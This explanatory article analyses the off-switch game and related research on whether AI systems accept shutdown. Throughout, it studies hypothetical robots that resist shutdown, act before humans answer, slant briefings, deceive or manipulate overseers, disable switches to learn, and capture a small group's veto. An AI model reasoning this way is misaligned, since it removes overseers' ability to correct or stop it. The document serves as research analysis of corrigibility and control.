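# How Robots Uncertain About Human Goals Can Gain by Influencing the Human's Shutdown Decision

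## The off-switch game and what it assumes about the human's decision

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that can stop a person from turning it off. It comes from AI safety research, but the worry behind it is old. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing pictured people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being turned off, since it could not reach its goal while off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed up the argument in a joke: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Sceptics answered that a machine would resist only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

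*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this dispute mathematically. It shows that a robot can have good reason to leave its off switch alone when it works for the human, is unsure what she wants, and treats her pressing the switch as evidence of what she wants. But the result takes her knowledge and her way of deciding as given. A robot that gains by learning her decision may gain more by influencing it first, for instance by choosing what she sees or by arguing with her.

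### Three moves and a reply

There are two players, a human and a robot. The robot has one action in view, say rearranging all of the human's appointments for the week. The action is worth some amount U to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows U. She cannot write her preferences down fully and correctly, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three options:

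- It can act at once, without asking. The payoff is U. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then makes the shutdown decision: she allows the action, for a payoff of U, or she switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The robot defers when it proposes an action, waits for the human's answer and abides by it. Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only aim is to maximise value for the human. So if the robot ever bypasses the human, it does so for her benefit.

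In the off-switch game, the robot chooses whether the human can turn it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that the model is meant to measure the robot's incentive to bypass oversight, which requires giving the robot a way to bypass it.

### The incentive to wait

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If the robot waits, it can expect E[π(U)·U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. If it does not wait, it takes the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

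Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

When Δ is positive the robot does best to wait, and when it is negative the robot does best to decide alone. A little algebra puts the same quantity in a more telling form:

Δ = min( E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] )

The left-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of acting at once, which equals the harm the human stops minus the good she blocks. The right-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, which equals the good she lets through minus the harm she lets through. The formula takes the minimum of the two because waiting has to beat both alternatives.

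A rational human allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. She never blocks a beneficial action or allows a harmful one, so neither term can be negative. In their first theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that with a rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here, the robot learns the sign of U from her answer before anything irreversible happens.

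The robot gains from waiting only if the human's decision depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, allowing the action with a fixed probability p, the robot would learn nothing about U from the decision, and waiting would be worth p·E[U], which can never exceed max(E[U], 0). Nate Soares and co-authors had earlier reached a more pessimistic result, in which they could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and shutting itself down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that result by interpreting the earlier setup as one in which the human's choice carries no information about U.

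The robot's uncertainty matters just as much. If the robot is certain that U equals some number u, the averages drop out and the formula becomes Δ = π(u)·u − max(u, 0). When u is positive, this equals −u·(1 − π(u)), which is at most zero because the only difference the human can make is to block a good action. When u is negative, it equals u·π(u), which is also at most zero because the only difference she can make is to let a bad action through. So a robot that is certain of U never gains by waiting, and unless u is exactly zero, it breaks even only if the human is sure to answer correctly.

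Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same two expressions in their Equation 4 but attach each to the opposite sign of U, apparently by mistake. As printed, both expressions would be zero or more whatever the human did, which contradicts the corollary they are meant to prove, that a robot certain of U should wait only for a rational human.

A robot that is certain but wrong will make the same calculation as one that is certain and right, and will bypass the human just as confidently. "The Off-Switch Game" therefore warns designers that an overconfident system will be hard to correct. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Raising its uncertainty further strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

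### A worked example

Suppose the robot believes that U is +5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, so it thinks the action is probably good but is far from sure.

| What happens | If U = +5 | If U = −5 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot waits, human is rational | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Robot waits, human errs 20% of the time | 4 | −1 | 2 |

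Without the human, the robot does best by acting, which is worth 1. If it waits for a rational human to decide, it gets 3, so Δ is 2. If she gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether U is positive or negative, waiting is worth 2 and Δ drops to 1. The robot still does better by deferring here because its own judgement is worse than hers.

If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, so the robot does better by waiting as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. That threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, as it always does when gains and losses are the same size. If the robot is instead 99% confident that U is +5, the theorem still holds, but waiting for a rational human is worth only 4.95, compared with 4.90 for acting. The robot then does better by acting without asking if the human errs more than 1% of the time.

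### Humans who make mistakes

The human with the flat 20% error rate comes from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They call a human p-rational if she picks the better option with probability p, so the one in the table is 0.8-rational. (Their main theorem, as printed, puts the chance of a right answer where the chance of a wrong one belongs. The last line of the proof has the correct formula, and it yields 2.)

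Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves use a human who errs less often when more is at stake. They call her noisily rational, and the label that has stuck to this kind of rule is the Boltzmann model. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy she is. As β shrinks towards 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit she is tossing a coin. Setting β at about 3.6 gives the 20% error rate of the worked example, where 5 units are at stake. The same woman would err about 6% of the time over a stake of 10, and about 43% of the time over a stake of 1. Readers who go on to other papers should check which way the symbol runs: Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use a β that is large when the human is rational.

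For this human, and for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive splits neatly in two:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the loss from being overruled if she did so at random. The robot's uncertainty multiplied by her average sensitivity to U offsets this loss. If that average is zero or negative, the robot has nothing to gain by waiting. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler understands little about driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

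That example is worrying because the calculation that justifies the car's behaviour would also justify the same behaviour in any robot that rates its owner's judgement low enough.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to how Wängberg and colleagues model mistakes, because their erring human formally minimises her own utility, which nobody does. They prefer to add random noise to how she values each option, so that she confuses options of similar value but rarely ones that are far apart. The objection is fair as psychology, but it changes the calculation little, because with only two options the formula for Δ depends only on the chance of a wrong answer at each value of U, which any model of error can provide. Benavoli and colleagues also let the robot learn the human's preferences from her past choices, and they again find that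 it must be uncertain about her utility if it is to leave its off switch alone.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game, a type of game in which a human and a robot share one payoff and only the human knows what it depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that most later papers build on, often abbreviated CIRL. Play starts with a random draw of a hidden parameter, θ, which fixes the human's preferences. The human observes θ and the robot does not, though both know the distribution it was drawn from. They then act step by step in a world both can see, each observing the other's actions. Because they share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone having to write teaching or learning into their goals.

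The idea is older than CIRL. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits Alan Fern and co-authors with introducing assistance games. In the Fern model, an assistant infers a hidden goal, but the human is treated as part of the environment. In CIRL, the human is a player who may change what she does because the robot is watching. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still starts from one informed and one uninformed agent who optimise a common reward.

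A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. An optimal policy pair is the pair of strategies that together earn the highest expected shared payoff, assuming the players can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ. In the off-switch game with a rational human, waiting is the robot's best response to her strategy, and the two strategies together form an optimal pair. If she errs or knows less than the robot, the robot's best response to her strategy may not be part of an optimal pair, so it matters which concept an author means.

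### What the model holds fixed

The proof that the robot should wait is short because so much is settled before the robot moves.

- The human knows U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, sharpen this condition. She does not need to know everything about the world, but she must know whatever the robot knows that bears on the decision. If the robot's observations add nothing to hers, some optimal policy pair has it always wait. If the robot knows something she doesn't, that guarantee is gone, even when she reasons perfectly.
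- The proposal is truthful. The robot names an action, and if she allows it, the robot carries out that action and no other.
- Nothing the robot does changes her rule. She may be rational or noisy, but π is the same function of U however the robot words its proposal and whatever it did beforehand.
- Her answer arrives in time and costs nothing. The action is worth U whether the robot takes it alone or with permission. Garber and colleagues note that this makes feedback free, and they credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results need it to be. In the worked example, a question that cost more than 2 to ask would wipe out the case for asking even a rational human.
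- There is one round. Neither player has to consider what today's answer will teach the robot for tomorrow.
- Her answer is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues flag this as an important limitation, since a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide.

The game also assumes that the human and robot have exactly the same payoffs and that both know the structure of the game. Among the researchers who have relaxed some of the game's assumptions, Garber and colleagues list Ryan Carey, who dropped the exact match of payoffs in 2018, and Wängberg and colleagues, who dropped the Boltzmann rule.

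"The Off-Switch Game" presents its model as a stand-in for messier situations, including ones that involve communication, deception and physical coercion. It suggests that its central lesson, that machines should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, carries over to those situations. That may well be true, but the theorem can't show it, because the formula for Δ takes π, the human's policy, as an input. None of the robot's three moves changes what the human knows or how she decides. If the robot had a move that did, Δ would no longer settle what it should do, because Δ compares deferring only with the other two original moves.

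## How much a robot can gain by influencing the answer

Suppose the robot can influence the human before she decides whether to shut it down. It might explain all the consequences of its plan, show her only the pleasant ones, or wait until she is tired. Call this influence m, and let c(m) be the amount it subtracts from the payoff the two players share. The robot can also choose to do nothing, which subtracts zero. The probability that she allows an action worth U was π(U) and is now π(U, m). The derivation below is not from the published papers, but it uses only their formula for waiting and a line of algebra.

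If the robot applies m, proposes its action and abides by her answer, it can expect

E[π(U, m)·U] − c(m)

Since π is a probability, π·U can be at most U when U is positive and at most 0 when U is negative. Either way it is at most max(U, 0), so

E[π(U, m)·U] − c(m) ≤ E[max(U, 0)] − c(m)

The term E[max(U, 0)] is what the robot would expect to get from a human who never errs. If influencing her doesn't add utility by itself, the most the robot can gain over leaving her alone is E[max(U, 0)] − E[π(U)·U]. This is the expected loss from her mistakes, which includes both the good she would block and the harm she would let through. In the running example, where she errs 20% of the time, the loss is 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot would accept a penalty of up to 1 to eliminate her mistakes.

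To gain the full 1, the robot has to make the human's answer depend more closely on U, because it does not know U and needs her to be right whatever U is. Steering her towards one answer cannot achieve this. If the robot pressures her into always saying yes, it gets only E[U], which it could have had by acting at once.

### What the bound depends on

The bound compares influencing the human with waiting for her answer, but the robot may have a better alternative than waiting. The robot that was 99% sure of its action can gain at most 0.05 over acting alone by influencing her, because even a perfect human would add only that much. If it can't act alone, it can gain up to 1, because her uninfluenced answer, with 20% errors, is worth 3.95, while a perfect answer is worth 4.95. So designers who prevent a confident robot from bypassing its overseer give it more to gain by influencing her.

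A robot can also change the value of the human's options, for example by making itself so indispensable that switching it off does damage. The bound still holds, because the robot shares the loss, and making an option worse cannot raise their shared payoff above max(U, 0).

This result no longer holds when the robot benefits from the influence itself, so that c(m) is negative. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example. A human wants one of three actions, each equally likely, and reports her preference accurately unless the robot manipulates her, which shifts her report by one place. A robot that knows about the shift can undo it and still pick the right action. The robot gets 2/3 on average without manipulating her and more if it does. Since her reports were already accurate without manipulation, the gain in this model must come from the manipulation itself. If the robot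 has misjudged how manipulation changes her reports, it corrects for the wrong shift and gets −2/3.

The bound is zero if the human is rational and knows U, and the influence has no value of its own. (If the robot knows something relevant that she does not, her answers can look mistaken to it however well she reasons, and the bound is positive.) The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the robot a reason to leave such a human's switch alone, but the robot has a reason to avoid influencing her only when the influence is costly or causes mistakes. Influence that costs nothing and leaves all her answers right has the same payoff as no influence, so the robot could just as well flatter her or lie to her about something irrelevant. If she minds being lied to, that belongs in c(m), but the robot has to know that she minds.

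The expectations in the bound are also based on the robot's own beliefs. If it thinks a flawless human errs 20% of the time, it expects a gain of 1 from influencing her when the true gain is zero, and it might sacrifice 0.5 of her welfare trying to get it. Overconfidence about U is worse, because the robot then treats refusals that should have corrected it as mistakes.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced that word for an AI system's readiness to accept correction, raised the worry that uncertainty about human goals may not make a system accept shutdown. Its example, which it calls overly simplistic, is a system told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The system might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. It would still resist being turned off by programmers who objected to the drugging,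 because their objection is not evidence about which drugs satisfy people more.

The remaining check on influence is the harm it does to the human. In a game with one human, the robot counts all of that harm. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers a system whose goal adds up welfare over a large population while only a few people can override it. If ten people can override a system that serves a million, ruining all ten lives reduces the welfare it counts by about one part in 100,000. Clark concludes that a correct welfare goal rules out destroying humanity but not controlling its veto. The exact threshold rests on stated assumptions, including that everyone's welfare counts equally and that the harm stays with the captured overseers. It also requires a system that is settled in its goal and sees no corrective value in being overridden. If the system did expect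 its overseers to catch its mistakes, it would also lose their corrections by capturing them, and that loss does not shrink as the population grows.

### An honest briefing and a slanted one

The bound does not restrict how the robot influences the answer. A choice between two briefings in the running example shows how much this matters.

| Influence | She allows it if U = +5 | She allows it if U = −5 | Chance of shutdown | Waiting is worth, before costs |
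|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 44% | 2 |
| Honest briefing | 90% | 10% | 42% | 2.5 |
| Slanted briefing | 100% | 25% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Cure for all mistakes | 100% | 0% | 40% | 3 |

The honest briefing halves both kinds of mistake. The slanted one emphasizes the benefits and skims over the risks, so she never blocks a good action but allows a harmful one more often than if the robot had kept quiet. The robot values the two briefings equally, so it prefers the slanted one if that is even slightly easier to give, say because it is shorter. Even a more slanted briefing would be better for the robot than saying nothing, as long as she allowed fewer than half of all harmful actions.

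This robot slants the briefing without any hidden agenda. It thinks the action is probably good for her and expects the slanted briefing to leave her better off on average. Its payoff depends on how good the outcome is for her, regardless of whether the briefing improved or reduced her understanding.

### The path through the human's answer

The same point has a graphical form. A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which the nodes are an agent's decisions, its payoffs and the other variables that matter, and arrows show what affects what. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as any diagram that contains the path

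D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the robot's first action, H is the human's request, D₂ is the robot's choice whether to obey, S is whether the robot really shuts down, and U is the human's utility. D₂ and S are separate because a robot may be willing to stop but unable to, for instance if it has started other systems that ignore the request. The game with influence is a case of this setup in which D₁ is the choice of m and deference fixes D₂ to follow H.

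Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define when an agent has a control incentive, which is roughly an interest in changing a variable because the change affects its own payoff. Let V be the agent's payoff under an optimal policy. Let V(X_d) be the payoff if the variable X took the value it would have taken under some other decision d, while everything else went on as before. The agent has a control incentive on X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is a situation it might face and an alternative d for which

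E[V(X_d)] ≠ E[V]

given what it knows in that situation. The definition covers problems with a single decision, which is what remains here once obedience is fixed.

Suppose the robot could cure all the human's mistakes, but using the cure would lower the payoff by 1.5. The robot will not use it, since 3 − 1.5 is less than the 2 it gets by leaving her alone. It still has a control incentive on her answer, because the payoff would be 3 instead of 2 if her answer came out as it would after the cure, without the 1.5 deduction. A control incentive therefore shows that a change in her answer could raise the payoff, but whether the robot makes that change depends on whether the gain exceeds the deduction.

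An older concept, the value of control, concerns what an agent would gain if it could choose a variable's value. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always value its opponent's immediate resignation in this sense, though it may have no means of bringing it about. A control incentive exists only if the agent's decision can affect the variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which used the older concept, made a still useful distinction between changing a variable for direct control and changing it for information. With a fitness tracker, an agent would change the wearer's physical activity for direct control, but the step count or the tracker's firmware for information. The human's answer matters to the robot as information if the robot hears it and then decides for itself whether to shut down, and as direct control if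 the human can shut the robot down herself.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive and proves a simple test for it. A diagram allows such an incentive on X, for some choice of numbers, if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a payoff. For example, suppose an algorithm picks posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect her opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the algorithm may gain by changing her opinions, perhaps by stirring up strong emotions that make her easier to predict.

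The shutdown problem by definition includes a path from D₁ through H to U, so the test always comes out positive. This holds whether the human is a rational adult or a toddler, and whether the robot's briefing is honest or slanted. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of incentives, because the results use only the structure of the diagram. The bound allows such comparisons, but it requires the robot's actual beliefs.

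The test can also mislead when it finds no incentive to influence the human's answer. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a robot that has no stake in her answer may still flatter her because it has a stake in how pleased she seems, and the flattery may change her answer.

### Telling manipulation from information

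Neither the robot's payoff nor the path its influence takes distinguishes informing the human from manipulating them, so the distinction requires a definition, and researchers have proposed different ones.

Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible system "not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". Their formal model defines manipulation more narrowly, as an action that, compared with some default, scores worse on the agent's ordinary goal if nobody presses the shutdown button but makes the programmers less likely to press it. They prove that the agent will prefer such an action if its designers set the reward for shutting down too low. If they set it too high, the agent will accept a worse score on its ordinary goal to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm the programmers.

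By this formula, the honest briefing in the table is manipulative if it takes any effort, since it lowers the chance of shutdown from 44% to 42%. Soares and colleagues say the formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a new subsystem accepts correction, and so honestly convince its programmers that they don't need the button. The formula suits their purpose because their agent wants whichever answer gives it more utility. The robot in the off-switch game wants the answer it believes is right, and a good briefing can make the human either more or less likely to choose shutdown. If the robot's probabilities were reversed, to 0.4 that the action is good and 0.6 that it is bad, the same honest briefing would make shutdown slightly more likely.

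Causal definitions of deception are based on beliefs instead. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses one that Ward developed with other co-authors. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if it would have been willing to use a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

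One example is a military bluff. A defender is strong 90% of the time, and when it is weak it still holds its ground so that its rival will not attack. The rival then has a false belief, because it acts as though the defender were strong and would attack if it knew the defender was weak. The defender intends the rival's restraint, because it would retreat if it were sure of not being attacked.

Both briefings in the table meet the intention condition, because the robot would not bother to give either one if the human's answer were guaranteed. Only the other two conditions can distinguish the briefings, and they do not always do so. If the robot hides a drawback it knows about and she concludes there is none, it has deceived her. But if the robot itself acts as if the action were good, it does not deceive her about that, even if its briefing is one-sided. A threat can also influence her answer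 without giving her any false belief.

Sahbane and colleagues also tested two ways to remove deception. In one of their games, an informed player reports a number and an uninformed one bets on it. The informed player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The first method removed the report's influence on the bet during training, and the informed player learned nothing because that influence was its only way to gain. The second method rejected candidate strategies that met the definition of deception, and it found the honest optimum. However, the games are tiny, and the second method checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a larger problem.

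Carey and Everitt judge the robot by its effects on the human instead of its intentions. Their central condition, vigilance, requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, given what she knows. An outsider can test this more easily than an intention because the test does not require access to the robot's internals. But vigilance protects only the shutdown decision. They acknowledge that a robot could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power and still satisfy their definition, as long as letting it continue was better for her overall.

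Soares and colleagues argue that penalising a robot for deception, even under a reasonable definition, leaves the original incentive in place. An agent that gains by changing its programmers' beliefs, and is penalised for "deception", has a reason to search for ways of changing their beliefs that fall outside the definition. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. In the running example, a penalty for causing false beliefs would leave the robot free to look for a true statement, or a well-chosen moment, that has the same effect on her as the slanted briefing.

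## Acting before the human can answer

Briefings, flattery and threats influence the human before she answers. A robot can also defeat her shutdown decision through timing. It can act before she replies, stay on after she says "off" because it expects to learn more, or leave a job in a state where stopping hurts her more than continuing. It can do all of this without misleading her, and may do it for her benefit.

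### When asking has a price

In the running example, waiting for a rational human's answer is worth 3 to the robot and acting at once is worth 1, so the robot will give up as much as 2 in value to get her answer. Delay can also lead it to act before she answers. If the opportunity has probability q of lapsing before she replies, and is worth nothing if it does, waiting is worth 3(1 − q), which falls below 1 once q exceeds 2/3.

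These margins shrink quickly as the robot grows more confident. A robot that is 99% sure of its action acts first if asking lowers its payoff by more than 0.05, or if the answer has more than about a 1% chance of coming too late.

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, whose 2022 analysis relaxed the game's assumptions one at a time, argue that in practice every question takes up the human's time and attention and leaves the robot idle while she decides. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be impossible to live with. A robot that shares the human's payoff will skip many of these questions. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to count that as a failure. The robot acts without giving the human a chance to stop it, which the original game treats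 as bypassing her, but it still values her feedback and shuts off if she tells it to.

Repetition also changes the value of an answer. If the same unknown U applied to 100 repetitions of the action, one answer from a rational human would raise the expected total to 300, compared with 100 for acting without asking. The first answer would therefore be worth 200 to the robot, and a second would be worth nothing. Because the robot would stop asking after the first answer, it would not find out if she changed her mind at round 40.

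Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, build a multi-step game around this choice. At each step, an already trained policy proposes an action. The robot either plays (carries out the action) or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts or oversees. The human can substitute another action or shut the system down only if the robot asks and she oversees. In every other case, the proposed action goes ahead. She cannot override a robot that plays because Overman and Bayati want to model settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

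Overman and Bayati's first theorem applies to games in which a single shared quantity, the potential, tracks what either player gains by changing strategy alone. It also requires that the human get no separate benefit from the robot's questions, which is a strong condition because a person may value them for keeping her informed about what the robot is doing. Under these conditions, if the robot gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human does not lose. When both players have identical payoffs, the theorem holds almost by definition, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. If each player's payoff also contains a private part of up to κ per step, the human can lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the players' discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that is 400κ.

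Overman and Bayati tested the version with identical payoffs, which penalizes both players for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The first test was a grid world where lava appeared on the route after the base policy had finished learning. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so leaving detours aside, asking was worthwhile once the risk passed about 0.4%. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening on about 28% of steps. In the second test, language models with 30 billion parameters played both roles in 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions. At risky steps, the robot asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. They leave a test with real people to future work.

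Real people may well make a difference here, because the game has another stable outcome, in which the robot never asks and the human never looks. Asking and overseeing help only when they happen together, so neither player gains by changing alone, however dangerous the next step is. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement can also be stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the burden of oversight alone without making things unsafe. In the grid world, the robot began by asking about half the time and the human by overseeing about half the time, so each could find out that the other was paying attention. A person who has got used to clicking "approve" gives the robot no such chance, and a robot that learns from her will stop asking.

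### Disabling the switch in order to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with a second source of information about U might disable its off switch until it has consulted that source.

Suppose the other source is right 95% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. A robot that follows it gets 0.57 × 5 − 0.02 × 5 = 2.75, which is less than the 3 it gets with a rational human but more than the 2 it gets with one who errs 20% of the time. If the human who errs might switch it off before the source reports, the robot would sacrifice up to 0.75 to prevent that.

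After the report, her answer no longer affects which option the robot prefers. If her mistakes are independent of the source's, the action is still good with probability 0.88 when the source favours it and she refuses it, and with probability 0.24 when the source opposes it and she allows it. The robot sides with the source in both cases. It could instead leave the switch alone and give her the report. If she followed the report, deferring would also be worth 2.75, but the robot would have to trust her to read it correctly.

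The problem goes away if the human is rational and knows U. The robot then can't learn anything about U that she doesn't already know, so the guarantee that Garber and colleagues prove for that case applies.

The robot can also treat the human's own answer as one more source of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, distinguishes hearing an answer from being bound by it. In his example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her he thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because he mishears her or she is fooling herself, he does better to book without asking than to defer. At 2%, Rob is willing to hear her answer, but he will book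 the hotel whatever she says.

The comparison with free information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to explain their theorem, therefore applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Free information never makes a decision worse if the robot can still choose after hearing it, but a robot that defers gives up that choice. Neth then gives a higher-stakes example in which Rob considers a plan against climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is fairly sure that people would accept this and slightly unsure that he would understand their answer, so he goes ahead. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they now have to get the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences right instead.

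*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay that sets out an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the robot need not have the other source yet. If it expects to learn later what it needs to know, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a robot that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. If the robot could only guess again or let people take over, letting them take over could easily be best. But it can also refuse to shut down, find out what people want and then make that.

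The same article relays an exchange on this between Stuart Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as one more action the robot could propose. If observing might do harm, the robot has reason to ask first, and if it is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. Yudkowsky replies that the robot can foresee a time when it has gathered all the evidence worth gathering, and will protect itself now so that it can act then.

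Russell is right about observing by itself. But the robot stays on to carry out a longer plan, to observe and then act, and nobody can call that plan harmless without knowing how well the robot will learn. His reply also depends on the robot believing the human's refusals. The robot with the 95% source would rather stay on than obey a human who errs 20% of the time, even without any guarantee of harmlessness.

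### A hundred rounds

Freedman and Gleave show that even a rational human can have trouble shutting the robot down when the game has more than one round. Their example has 100 rounds, and the robot can take two actions, a and b. Each round of a is worth −1 and each round of b is worth +1, but only the human knows this. She can say "off", but the robot decides whether to comply, and it can also do nothing for a round and stay on.

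The robot proposes a in the first round and the human says "off". It correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game it would then have no reason to stay on. Here it has 99 rounds left and knows nothing about b, so it stays on, takes no action that round, and proposes b in the next one. If it thought b equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, it would expect 49.5 from staying on and 0 from shutting down. Even a 1% chance that b is good would be worth 0.99, so as long as asking has no penalty, the robot will stay on if any untried action has some chance of being good.

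"Off" can mean either that the human rejects a or that she wants an emergency stop. She can reject a only by switching the robot off, so the robot reads "off" as a judgment of a. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two meanings by having the human send a shutdown command along with her preferences. The command works as an emergency stop, and its value does not depend on the current task.

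Freedman and Gleave's repair is a third answer, "wait", which means that the robot should not carry out the proposal but may stay on. If b is worth doing, a rational human will now answer the proposal of a with "wait". When she says "off" instead, the robot can infer that b is no good either, and it has nothing to gain by staying on. (It has nothing to lose either, if idling is free, so strictly speaking it is indifferent.)

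The repair fails even if the human makes only rare mistakes. Suppose she picks the wrong one of the two words 1% of the time, and the robot again starts out thinking b is equally likely to be good or bad. After an "off" there is a 1% chance that b is good. The robot can stay on, propose b twice more, and act only if she says yes both times. It expects to gain about 0.95 this way, so it ignores the "off". The gain comes from the many rounds at stake, and it would vanish if asking the two extra questions reduced the robot's payoff by more than that.

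Mistakes are also more likely in a long game, because a plan that runs over many rounds is hard to judge. Freedman and Gleave suggest that she approve only plans in which the robot keeps asking her about small, simple steps. This makes her answers more reliable, but the number of questions grows with the number of rounds. Because each question lowers the robot's payoff, the robot has a reason to reject exactly those plans. Benavoli and colleagues, whose model also has a single exchange, leave the repeated game for later work.

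Freedman and Gleave suggest that such failures may still be graceful, and they call for research on how graceful they are. In their examples, the robots typically pause, look for more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that the human refused.

This holds in the 100-round game because the robot believes the human when she refuses action a, and because sitting out a round does no harm. But if the robot is 99% sure of its action and the human errs 20% of the time, a refusal lowers its confidence only to about 96%, and the action is still worth about 4.6 on average. If the robot is free to decide after hearing her, it will take the action she refused. Idling can also do harm, as in Russell's examples of a robot that uses up scarce resources or blocks the train tracks. And a robot that skips the question because asking is too burdensome does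 not pause at all. If the skipped question was about the colour of the sky, it is then too late for the human to correct what the robot did.

### Making it expensive to stop

A robot that always obeys can still make shutting it down worse for the human, sometimes just by being useful. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that aims to preserve a person's power, roughly her ability to achieve many different goals. The robot decides whether she has a working pause button and a working destroy button. Each button gives her one more option, but she has less power whenever the robot isn't running to help her. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reports simulations in which her power is 100 with the robot running and 90 without it. In some settings, the robot enables the pause button but withholds the destroy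 button, because she can undo a pause, while destruction would leave her power at 90 permanently.

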